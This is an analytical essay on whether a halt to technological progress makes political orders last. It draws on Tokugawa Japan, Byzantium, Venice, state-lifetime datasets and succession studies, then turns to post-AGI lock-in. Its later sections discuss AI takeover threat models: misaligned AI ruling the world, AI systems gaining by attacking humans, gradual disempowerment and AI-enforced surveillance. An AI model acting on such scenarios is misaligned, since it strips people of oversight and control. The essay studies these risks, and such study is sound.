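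If the model is right, blocking technology makes some rulers safer, as it may have done for the shoguns. But the model assumes that new technology can weaken rulers, so it can't be evidence for that claim. It also implies that the most secure regimes don't need to block technology. We should then expect long-lived regimes in both static and inventive societies, and a ban on new technology would often be a sign that a ruler feared losing power.

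Established companies can obstruct change too. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that breakthroughs need many competing experiments, while centralised systems are better at refining what already exists. He describes established firms lobbying for longer patents and for licensing rules that keep competitors out. His Soviet example suggests that stagnation can be dangerous for rulers. Soviet planners left little room for experiment, and the Soviet Union collapsed as the computer revolution took off elsewhere, though the timing alone doesn't show that falling behind in computing caused the collapse.

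### Lucky exceptions?

Britain alone shows that slow technological change isn't necessary for a state to survive for centuries or keep its institutions. But Britain and Venice may have been lucky, and rapid change may still be dangerous for most states. France industrialised in the same century as its neighbours, and since 1789 it has had five republics, two empires and several kings.

Luck could easily explain Britain's survival. A state with a 0.5% chance of collapsing every year would still have about an 18% chance of lasting the 337 years from 1689 to 2026, so we can't infer from Britain's survival that its yearly risk of collapse was especially low. Water also kept most armies out of both states, the lagoon for Venice and the Channel for Britain, and this may have mattered more than anything about their technology.

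A harder objection is that much faster change would have broken even these states. Industrial output per person in Britain quadrupled between 1800 and 1860, growing about 2.3% a year. Parliament didn't give Manchester its own members until 1832, or give many of its factory workers the vote until 1867. If the same growth had taken six years, reform at that pace would have come decades too late. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves say the aristocracy survived partly because it had a long time to make concessions.

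Russia partly supports this objection. Its industry grew quickly from the 1890s under a tsar who conceded very little, and revolutions broke out in 1905 and 1917. But both came during wars that Russia was losing, so they are weak evidence about technology. The objection is still reasonable, because Britain's experience shows only that a state can survive change at that speed. If the danger comes from invention outpacing reform, slower change would help by giving governments more time to adapt, and a government that reformed quickly could cope with faster change.

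## The cases compared with each other and with hundreds of other states

In these six cases, the stable periods were not consistently the ones with slow technological change. Britain kept its constitution while it industrialised, and Egypt broke apart three times although its farmers and soldiers rarely changed their methods.

| | Tokugawa Japan, 1603–1868 | Pharaonic Egypt, c. 3000–30 BCE | Byzantium, 395–1453 | Qing China, 1644–1912 | Venice, 1297–1797 | Britain since 1689 |
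|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Weapons static, farming improved slowly | Very static, except c. 1650–1450 BCE | Fairly static | Fairly static, with new crops | Inventive until the 16th century | Rapid change |
| State survival | High | Three breakdowns, then foreign conquests | High, apart from 1204–61 | High | High | High, but most of Ireland left |
| Institutional continuity | High, though merchants gained power | Very high in form | High in form, with large changes | High, though provinces gained power after 1850 | High, though the doge lost power | High in form, but power passed to voters |
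| Ruler security | High | Varied greatly | Low after 602 | High until 1912 | High after 1355 | High |
| Internal peace | High from 1638 to the 1860s, with many protests | Low in the Intermediate Periods | Low after 602 | High from 1681 to the 1790s, then very low | High in the city after 1355 | Fairly high in Great Britain after 1746, low in Ireland |
| Isolation | Strong until 1853 | Strong at first, weak from the 7th century BCE | Weak, but with a well-defended capital | No equal rival until 1839 | Lagoon | Channel |
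| Succession | Hereditary, with heirs from branch families if needed | Usually father to son | No law | Emperor usually chose a son | Election, partly by lot | Hereditary, under rules set by Parliament |
| Main internal strain | Lords' debts | Provincial governors and failed floods | Rival generals | Population growth and too few posts | Families shut out of power | Demands for the vote, and Ireland |
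| What ended it | Foreign threat, then revolt | Drift and perhaps drought in the Old Kingdom, finally conquest | Crusaders in 1204, Ottomans in 1453 | Mutiny and provincial secession | French conquest | Still in place |

Most of these states were hard to invade. Byzantium had dangerous enemies on several borders, but its capital was extremely hard to storm. Ambitious people also tended to have more to gain inside the existing order than outside it. A Byzantine general needed the capital's money to pay his troops, a daimyo already ran his own domain, and a Venetian noble could bid for the best trade routes. Egypt's provincial governors were the exception, since by the end of the Old Kingdom the king had little left to offer them.

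In other respects the six cases have little in common. Byzantium's rulers were insecure, but its state kept recovering, while Qing emperors kept their throne through wars that killed tens of millions of their subjects. Foreign armies or the threat of them helped end most of these political orders, but better foreign technology was decisive only in Japan.

All six states are famous because they lasted, so we can't learn why they lasted by comparing them only with one another. States that collapsed early may have had the same advantages. Earlier shogunates, for example, were surrounded by the same sea as the Tokugawa.

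### How long states usually last

Arbesman (2011) took the lifetimes of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, and found that they were consistent with a constant hazard rate. They lasted about 220 years on average, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.45%. If the risk is constant, the share of states that last at least *t* years is

e^(−*t*/220).

By this estimate, a state has a 30% chance of lasting 265 years, as the Tokugawa shogunate did, so its length needs no special explanation. The chance of lasting a thousand years is 1.1%. That is small for any one state picked in advance, but in a sample of 324 states we would expect three or four to last that long by luck.

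Two curves more flexible than a constant rate fitted Arbesman's data better. He preferred the constant rate because it has only one number to estimate, and because no tested theory justified anything more complicated. With 41 empires, though, a moderate change in risk with age would be hard to detect.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used much larger samples and reached a different conclusion. They analysed 324 premodern states from the MOROS ("mortality of states") dataset and 291 from Seshat, a databank of past societies that historians and archaeologists maintain. In both, a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe and the Americas. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) contrasts this with human ageing, in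 which the risk of death doubles every six or seven years and never levels off enough for many people to live past 100.

To see roughly how ageing affects a state's odds of survival, suppose its yearly risk of ending rises evenly from zero to 0.76% over 200 years and then stays there. The average lifetime is still about 220 years, but the share of states that last *t* years, for any *t* above 200, becomes e^(−0.0076(*t* − 100)).

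| | Years | Share lasting as long, constant risk | Share lasting as long, rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa Japan | 265 | 30% | 29% |
| Qing China | 268 | 30% | 28% |
| Egypt's New Kingdom | 481 | 11% | 6% |
| Egypt's Old Kingdom | 526 | 9% | 4% |
| Byzantium to 1204 | 809 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Venice | about 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The lifespans of Tokugawa Japan and Qing China look ordinary whether or not a state's risk of ending rises with age, but those of Byzantium and Venice look ordinary only if it doesn't. If the risk does rise, we would expect one or two states out of 324 to last as long as Byzantium, and probably none to last as long as Venice. Luck would then be a much weaker explanation for those two, although both are on this list because they lasted so long.

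Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose with age and then levelled off, while Arbesman found that it didn't change with age. Neither result fits the idea that political settlements become more secure with time when technology stands still, since old states should then be safer than young ones. Even if individual states didn't become more secure, the average risk should fall as weak ones drop out, as may have happened among Roman and Byzantine emperors.

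### Missing states and disputed endings

The evidence that states became more likely to end as they aged depends heavily on how many ended young. If the risk were constant and states lasted 220 years on average, about 66 of 324 would end within 50 years. In the simplified version with rising risk, only 15 would. A dataset that misses most short-lived states would therefore make young states look safer than they were.

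Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, tests whether short-lived states are missing from the historical record. Archaeologists may never find traces of a state that collapsed after a few years, and historians may classify it as a rebellion. He gives the example of England's republican Commonwealth, which lasted eleven years. Most of the Seshat data also describe societies at hundred-year intervals, so they can miss a state that began and ended between two of the sampled dates.

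In his model every state faces the same constant risk, *λ*ₛ, but its chance of entering the dataset grows with the time it lasted, at a rate *λ*ₚ. The number of recorded states with a lifetime of *t* years is then proportional to

e^(−*λ*ₛ*t*) × (1 − e^(−*λ*ₚ*t*)).

If *λ*ₚ were 1% a year, a state that lasted 10 years would have about a 10% chance of being in the data. The chance would be 39% for one that lasted 50 years and 86% for one that lasted 200. A recorded average of 220 years would then correspond to a true average of about 160.

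This model has the same number of parameters as Scheffer's and fits the MOROS data almost exactly as well, but it fits the Seshat data slightly less well. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing result, and he notes that Scheffer and colleagues had themselves warned of a bias against poorly documented states. But it is now hard to tell from lifetimes alone whether states became more fragile as they aged or fragile young states are missing from the records.

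The states' endings are also hard to compare. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources by force from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. Luke Kemp, who researches societal collapse, took the dataset's dates from expert opinion and set no fixed threshold for what counts as an end. Some endings are complete collapses, while others are changes of regime, such as Rome's change from republic to empire or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another.

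Kemp discusses the problem of dating a state's end in a BBC article reprinted by the Bangladesh Post as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Counting from 395, Byzantium lasted 1,058 years if it ended in 1453, 809 years if it ended in 1204, and roughly 250 years if it ended in the seventh century, when it lost a great deal of land to the Arabs. The shortest of these lifespans could make it a fairly typical state. To allow for such disputes, the researchers used both early and late estimates. They also found the same ageing pattern after removing dynasties, which often end because of a family quarrel.

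Venice isn't in the dataset. Kemp left out city-states, along with 30 other polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain. The 30 include the "Venetian Empire" and the Papal States, which the popes governed for more than a thousand years. Luck alone would produce only three or four states in the sample that lasted a thousand years, so leaving out two candidates matters.

### Slow technology was normal

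Nearly every state in these samples had slow technological change, yet they lasted only about two centuries on average.

Static technology was so common that finding it among the longest-lived states proves little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 324 states were technologically static and that eight of the 324 lasted 800 years. Even if technology made no difference, we would expect about seven of the eight to be static, and the chance that all eight were static would be about 54%. Neither MOROS nor Seshat has enough fast-changing premodern states to test whether static ones lasted longer.

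The large samples therefore can't establish that slow change had no effect. Perhaps the same states would have lasted only a century if their technology had changed as quickly as Britain's. But any benefit from slow change was too small to make the typical state last more than a few generations.

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several things that might weaken a state over two centuries, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. All of these can get worse while tools and weapons stay the same. Kemp also cites an analysis of 168 historical crises, in which the average state lasted about 201 years. This agrees with the other figures, although a database of crises is poorly suited to finding states that avoided them.

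Some direct evidence of declining resilience comes from early farmers. The Pueblo peoples of the south-western United States went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, or one every 195 years on average. In each crisis their population and maize harvests fell and violence rose. Just before a collapse, populations there and among Europe's first farmers took longer to recover from shocks such as droughts. Most of these communities weren't states, so they are only a loose parallel. But their slower recoveries make it more believable that something was building up, since Wand's missing states can't explain them.

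### Who inherits the throne

Succession rules explain a good deal about how secure European rulers were. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs of 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, with election and with agnatic seniority, under which the throne passes to the ruler's eldest brother before any of his sons.

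In their theory, a monarch faces two dangers. If he has no clear heir, his supporters can't count on rewards after he dies, and they may start planning for the struggle that will follow. If he names an heir, that person has a motive to get rid of him. A young son is the safest choice because he gives the monarch's supporters someone to rally around and, unlike a brother close to the monarch's age, is young enough to wait for the throne.

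| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share overthrown from within | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Overthrows per year of rule | 0.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% |

The last row is the second divided by the third. Byzantine rulers, with no succession law, had a risk of about 3.6% a year over their whole history, close to the figure for elective monarchies. (The later Byzantine emperors are part of this sample.)

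Perhaps only secure kings were strong enough to impose primogeniture, which would make the rule a sign of security and not its cause. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods within the same state, and the hazard of being overthrown was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison rules out permanent differences between states, such as geography, as the explanation, but a king could still have become powerful first and changed the law afterwards. They also counted a new law only once a succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived a year on the throne, which leaves out some of the failures.

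Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, summarises a later study that gives better evidence on cause. The study covers 28 states over 800 years and uses the natural deaths of monarchs, whose timing has little to do with politics. Civil war became substantially more likely when a monarch died, but the increase was smaller where the throne was hereditary.

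The evidence that primogeniture helped states themselves survive is weaker. Of the 19 states in the 2014 study that always used it, ten still existed in 1800, and foreign enemies had conquered only one. Most of the others had merged with a neighbour through a royal marriage or inheritance. All 11 states that never used it lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. But six of those nine, including Serbia, Bosnia and Byzantium, lay in the path of Ottoman expansion, and primogeniture might not have saved them. Primogeniture even seems to have made monarchs more vulnerable to foreign enemies for the first two or three centuries, perhaps because it put children and incompetents in command.

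Other family arrangements mattered too. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, found that European monarchs with more living relatives were less likely to lose their thrones. Male relatives mainly protected them from outsiders, while female relatives also lowered the risk from within the family. Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, uses marriage and inheritance customs to explain how long more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs stayed in power, and disputes the common view that Europe's rulers were unusually secure.

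Venice was a republic, so it falls outside Kokkonen and Sundell's sample, but it shows that an elected ruler can also be safe, at least in an office with little power.

European rulers became safer in the same centuries that European technology began to change faster. Kokkonen and Sundell cite the criminologist Manuel Eisner's count of 1.1 rulers murdered per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. If new technology were a major danger to rulers, one would expect the opposite. Better succession laws may have hidden some of technology's effect, but Kokkonen and Sundell found no clear trend over time after allowing for succession, parliaments and foreign threats.

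The length of Chinese emperors' reigns varied surprisingly little between periods. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, and half were over within ten years. These centuries include the Song dynasty, when the Chinese developed gunpowder weapons and movable type. But reigns also ended through illness and old age, so a modest effect of technology on coups could easily go unnoticed.

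### New weapons and larger states

The evidence that technology explains the size of states is stronger. In 2022 Peter Turchin and colleagues used Seshat to test 17 possible reasons why societies became larger and more complex. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

This supports part of the argument from maturity. Mounted armies made it possible to conquer and hold more land, which put small neighbouring states in greater danger. An end to military invention would have spared them that danger. But these armies also helped to build large empires, so overall they could have made states either more or less durable.

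Large states don't necessarily last longer. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of states in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed internally, and neighbours annexed the rest. Few rivals could invade the largest states, but all of these eventually collapsed from within as growing populations filled the available elite positions.

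The simulation can't show that real states fell through internal collapse, because the modeller built that process into it. It also fits Egypt badly, since simulated states that formed after such a collapse lasted only about 200 years, whereas Egypt's Middle and New Kingdoms lasted 405 and 481 years.

### Inequality and reform

Kemp offers a broader explanation of collapse in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), based on more than 400 societies. He calls large, hierarchical states "Goliaths". According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, features that make them look strong, such as autocracy and complexity, also hide their weaknesses. *The People's History of Collapse*, a review of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from it that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them resilient.

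The six cases support this only in part. Britain's Parliament probably avoided a revolution by extending the vote, and feuding elites badly damaged Byzantium. But Venice had its longest period of internal peace after its nobles made power hereditary, and Tokugawa Japan was both peaceful and openly unequal. Inequality may be dangerous mainly when people who lose out have the means to organise, which Venetian commoners and Japanese villagers largely lacked.

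Scheffer's co-author Timothy Lenton drew a different lesson in a University of Exeter press release, saying that the societies that survived crises and went on much longer had to reinvent themselves. Byzantium did so after the Arab conquests and Britain through its Reform Acts, while the Qing changed their institutions little and coped badly with the large revolts. If Lenton is right, a state that keeps its institutions unchanged may be less likely to survive, even if its technology hardly changes.

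## What the cases suggest about humans and AI after progress ends

The historical record gives little reason to think that an end to invention would by itself make a human–AI arrangement last. Finnveden and colleagues' case for lasting institutions rests mostly on what AI could do for a government, not on an end to invention. They give foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion as examples of what has brought governments down before, and use them to argue that past instability is weak evidence of instability in a world with AGI. AI progress is currently fast, so any arrangement that follows its end is hypothetical.

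### Foreign intervention

Foreign armies ended Byzantium and the Venetian Republic, and an American fleet set off the fall of the Tokugawa. Finnveden and colleagues also use Japan as an example. Citing Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), they write that Japan, while isolated, "almost completely suppressed the use of guns" and then rearmed after the fleet's visit in 1853.

Japanese villagers kept thousands of guns, so the government did not nearly abolish the weapon. The point about foreign pressure still holds. Japanese gun design had barely changed for two centuries, yet the shogunate ordered modern guns within two years of the fleet's arrival. If anything, the foreign threat had a larger effect than this suggests, because the shogunate also gave up the controls that had kept the lords weak.

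A world government would have no foreign enemies. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. They suggest that rivals who distrust each other could jointly design AI systems to uphold a compromise, then give those systems the weapons to enforce it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes a version without a world government, in which two countries build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty and check each other's systems. That would require a far better understanding of what goes on inside AI systems than anyone has now.

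Civil war would still be possible without foreign enemies. Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up when it had no strong neighbour, and the Taiping armies came from inside China.

### Ageing and death

European civil wars became more likely when a monarch died, and the struggles after Manuel I's death in 1180 left Byzantium vulnerable to the crusaders. AI systems don't age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. Medicine might also end ageing in people.

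It's unclear how much this would matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

The European figures also suggest a limited benefit from having a ruler who never ages. If the yearly risk of overthrow from within stayed the same and nothing else could end a reign, an ageless king would rule for an average of about 143 years under primogeniture, 28 in Byzantium and 25 in an elective monarchy. The risk might well rise, though. Kokkonen and Sundell think a young son is the safest heir because he has time to wait for the throne, but the son of an ageless king would never inherit it by waiting.

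MacAskill raises the more extreme possibility that Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself if he had been able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one person could come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness. They think newly designed AI systems would be easier to keep loyal than copied humans.

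### Technological and social change

Trade brought new families onto Venice's Great Council, and factories helped British workers to organise and win the vote. Finnveden and colleagues think such upheavals could end even before technological maturity. They find it implausible that an invention would let a weak faction overtake a coalition that is far ahead and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes.

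An end to invention would directly remove only one source of instability, new technology, and only part of that. Japan's merchants gained power over indebted lords without any important new machine, and Egypt's governors turned their posts into family property. New beliefs were also dangerous, as in the Shimabara and Taiping rebellions, and people might keep creating religions and ideologies after technological progress ends.

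Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that stops all philosophical progress for fear of changing its values. The shogunate's attempt to stamp out Christianity is a discouraging precedent, since it helped cause the only serious fighting in two centuries.

### Internal rebellion

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish coups that a government's essential supporters launch or allow from revolts that succeed even though those supporters stay loyal. Most Byzantine usurpers came to power through such coups. AI soldiers and officials that shared the government's goals would end them.

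Surveillance could prevent the second kind. In 2022, renting eight chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. If software as capable as a human had existed, having one AI watch each person day and night would have cost about $88,000 per person per year. Computing prices have fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring that yearly cost below $900 per person. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

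All this assumes that someone has solved the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem can probably be solved well enough for this purpose, given enough time and effort. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world if people deploy AGI widely without solving it.

### Progress elsewhere

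Steamships and better guns reached Japan and China from countries that had kept inventing. If there were nothing left to invent, nobody could get ahead in this way. This is the strongest reason to expect technological maturity to bring more stability than the Tokugawa or the Qing enjoyed.

Choosing to freeze technology offers no such protection. Finnveden and colleagues mention a government that relies on less capable AI systems because their goals are more stable. That government would have to stop everyone else from building better ones. Like the shogunate, it would be safe only as long as nobody outside its control kept inventing.

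### Whether the strong need the weak

Japanese lords and their villagers had an understanding that they wouldn't shoot at each other, partly because the lords needed the villagers' rice. AI systems, by contrast, may not need anything from humans.

In the repeated game between a ruler and a lord, peace could last if each side gave next year at least half the weight of this one, because a year of peace was worth 3 points and a year of hostility only 1. A lord at war with his villagers would have lost his income, so hostility hurt him too. Suppose instead that AI systems can grow, build and guard everything themselves, so that they lose nothing in later years by breaking with humans. A year of hostility is then worth 3 points, the same as a year of peace, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1. Anyone who gives next year less weight than this one does better by attacking, so peace would depend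 on what the AI systems, or the people who control them, value.

Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about states in *Position* (2025), a conference paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. They think governments and economies have served people's interests because both needed people to take part. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. AI could also give that state unprecedented influence over culture, which might make it harder for people to organise against it. This could happen without AI systems seizing power. If they're right, people might have lost most of their bargaining power by the time progress ended, and no later invention would restore it.

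The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that this argument assumes today's institutions are well enough aligned with people to correct their own mistakes. The historical cases partly support the objection. Lords depended on their villagers, yet some villages still handed over 70% of their rice. A ruler who needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them well.

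The samurai are a closer parallel to people whose work nobody needs. Japan had almost no wars for them to fight after 1615, but they kept receiving hereditary stipends for two and a half centuries. The stipends shrank, and a new government eventually abolished them. A group can therefore keep an income long after its original job has gone, which gives some mild support to the hope that people could live on shares in AI companies or on public payments. But the samurai still had weapons and ran much of the government, and their income depended on a regime that was willing to pay it.

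### Unequal abilities and loyal enforcers

People in the historical cases were close enough in ability that a Byzantine general could do an emperor's job and a villager with a matchlock could kill a samurai. Future AI systems may be much more capable than any human, and that gap could make war between humans and AI less likely. In Hoffman's model, two evenly matched rulers fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost of setting up an army. If one side finds it ten times as hard to raise resources, the prize must be worth at least 121 times that cost. For a smaller prize, the weaker side would keep the peace because fighting would be too expensive, and it would have to accept whatever terms it got.

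AI systems may also think much faster than people. Finnveden and colleagues note that if wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, a human would live through much turmoil in one year. In a society running a hundred times as fast as ours, the 220-year lifespan of an average ancient empire would pass in 2.2 calendar years. An end to invention would remove the technological causes of this turmoil, but rivals could still quarrel and change sides just as fast.

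Past enforcers could also change sides. In 1911 the Qing dynasty's own modern troops began the mutiny that brought it down. Reliably loyal AI enforcers would remove this danger, but they would also remove a check on bad rulers. And if copies of one system filled the whole army, anything that turned one of them could turn them all. Basil II survived a major revolt by his generals because he could get troops from Kyiv, but a world government would have no outside power to ask for troops. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about outside attacks is whether a computer hack might do worldwide damage where power was centralised but not where it was spread out.

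### Population, climate and succession among AI systems

The Qing population took about a century to double. AI systems could multiply as quickly as someone supplied hardware and electricity, so they could run short of both much sooner unless an authority limited copying. With progress over, nobody could count on a better chip to ease the shortage, as maize and sweet potatoes had for a while in China. Competition for posts might be easier to avoid. MacAskill expects people to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and a system with no wish for office wouldn't resent missing out on it.

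Natural disasters look less threatening. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That is roughly one in a million per year, and a state with that yearly risk of ending would last about a million years on average. The most likely causes are asteroids and volcanoes that block out the sun, and a civilisation of AI systems could survive these on nuclear power or stored energy. People need food and catch diseases that can't infect a computer, so a disaster could kill the humans in a shared society and leave its AI systems running.

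*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would never help it trample on other countries. A guarantee about today's system isn't enough if that system helps to build a successor without one. The paper therefore proposes that each system refuse to help build the next unless the next will have the same guarantee. But steering an AI system is already hard, and making the result last through many generations would presumably be harder. If each handover had a 99.9% chance of success, the guarantee would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand of them.

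Technological maturity would help a good deal here, because once nobody could design a better system, there would be no need for successors. Finnveden and colleagues also note that if an institution never improved its AI, it would never have to test a system more capable than its testers.

Some drift could continue even after AI progress ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions shape AI development, AI changes the economy, and institutions adapt and shape the next round of development. Without further AI progress, institutions and the economy could still change each other. People could keep formal authority while AI systems make more and more of the decisions, much as Japan's emperors reigned in Kyoto while others governed.

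### Whether large institutions decay

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson draws on a range of other systems to explain why he suspects that a world government would decay from within. Programmers keep adapting software to new features, hardware and customers, and each change makes once-separate parts depend on one another. Further changes become harder, until someone discards the program and writes a new one. Laws become tangled in a similar way, though occasionally a ruler cleans them up, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Industries dominated by a few firms innovate less than competitive ones, and empires rise and fall. Hanson asks whether global institutions are more like these systems or more like open competition, in which new entrants replace failing ones.

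He leaves the question open, and some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. Older firms grow more slowly, but he acknowledges that firms' death rate doesn't seem to depend on age. In 2023 he added Scheffer and colleagues' finding that states became more likely to end as they aged, but missing records of short-lived states may explain some of that. His software example also depends on constant change outside the program, and there would be less of that after technological progress ended. Still, the Qing barely changed their institutions and the country outgrew them, so an institution can fail without technological change around it.

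Finnveden and colleagues reply that AI would let an institution undo its decay. The institution could keep copies of its AI systems in many places and compare them to detect faults. It could also restart an AI system exactly as it was at the founding and ask it to judge a new dispute. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

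Copying could be a powerful way to preserve values. Suppose each copy of an AI has a 1% chance of changing its values in any year. At the end of the year the copies vote, and the institution resets any that disagree with the majority. The original values are lost only if most copies change in the same year.

| Copies | Chance that most change in one year | Average time before that happens |
|---|---|---|
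| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2.9 million years |

The table's figures apply only if the copies change independently. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that something changes all of them together, such as an argument they all find persuasive, the values will last at most 1,000 years on average, however many copies there are. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving each copy the facts in a different order, and having supervisors who haven't heard the argument check those who have. An institution could also refuse to let its systems hear such arguments.

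"AGI and Lock-In" acknowledges doubts about whether AI could keep a society stable. Error correction protects stored data, but an AI system has to learn about the world, and its goals may be mixed up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be. Its goals could also shift if the concepts used to define them changed meaning. The paper reports no known credible objection to total stability, but it can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Its most confident claim is about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because such a society could stop changing altogether. For a trillion years, it judges stability more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

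Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and software can in principle last for ever, yet their values often change. He also doubts that an AI system would store its values in a separate part that learning couldn't change. Finnveden and colleagues don't assume that it would, so they and Hanson mainly disagree about whether supervision and resets could make up for the lack of such a part.

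Resets address changing values better than they address Hanson's tangle of rules. A judge restored from the founding would still have to understand centuries of law before ruling, and whoever explained it could influence the verdict. Catching up would be easier in a world that had changed little since the founding, so an end to progress would make resets more dependable.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson later described the opposite danger, that a world government might work too well. He had proposed *futarchy*, in which people vote on goals and betting markets then choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He worries that a world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself while pleasing its residents might suppress every rival while its population comfortably shrank towards extinction.

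### From a short hold on power to a long one

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that the variance in how valuable the long-term future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. These reasons include an end to invention, AI-run institutions, immortality, concentrated power and the settlement of space.

He also thinks rulers wouldn't need perfect stability at the start. A government secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the government becomes safer with each period. If its chance of falling stayed at 10% per period, it would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods (10,230 years) and would eventually fall. If the risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would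 have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

The Tokugawa did something like this for a few decades, when they followed a military victory with a system of hostages and required attendance, so that they didn't need to keep winning wars. But the large samples of past states show no general tendency for states to become safer with age. To reach escape velocity, governments would need tools that no past government had, and MacAskill's case depends on AI supplying them.

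*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post at Crooked Timber, objects that MacAskill's book treats technology as the cause of lock-in and ignores the institutions that preserve a variety of values. The historical cases support the emphasis on institutions. Succession rules greatly affected how safe European monarchs were, and Britain's Parliament survived industrialisation by sharing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that technologies often become entrenched more through sunk costs, routines and small accidents than through technical superiority. Early decisions about who may own, copy or overrule AI systems could therefore last for reasons largely unrelated to what is left to invent.

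### Stable for whom

A stable arrangement needn't be a good one. Venice had more than four centuries of calm under a council that most Venetians could never join. The Tokugawa kept the peace partly by threatening to kill whole villages.

An unequal order might be even harder to escape with AI. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need to spy on anyone, because designers could create a population that sincerely approved of the regime. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, argues that even well-meaning designers will give an AI system incomplete goals, because people can't list everything they value at any one time. Those goals will leave out things that later generations consider important, and if the system then dominates government, those generations may be unable to correct it.

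Finnveden and colleagues suggest making only part of the political order permanent, so that an institution resists all change except what people endorse, for example through a vote or moral reflection. They argue that a government could make revolution impossible and still let the population change the system through elections. Britain's constitution survived in roughly this way, but Parliament often made concessions only under the threat of disorder. If revolution were impossible, Parliament would no longer face that threat, and elections would matter only if the AI systems controlling the weapons continued to obey the results.

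AI systems could also be the ones that suffer. Finnveden and colleagues admit that some of their methods, such as frequent resets and certain kinds of testing, would be seriously unethical if applied to human minds. If AI systems can be harmed in similar ways, an arrangement that kept humans safely in charge for a million years might be a moral catastrophe for the AI systems.
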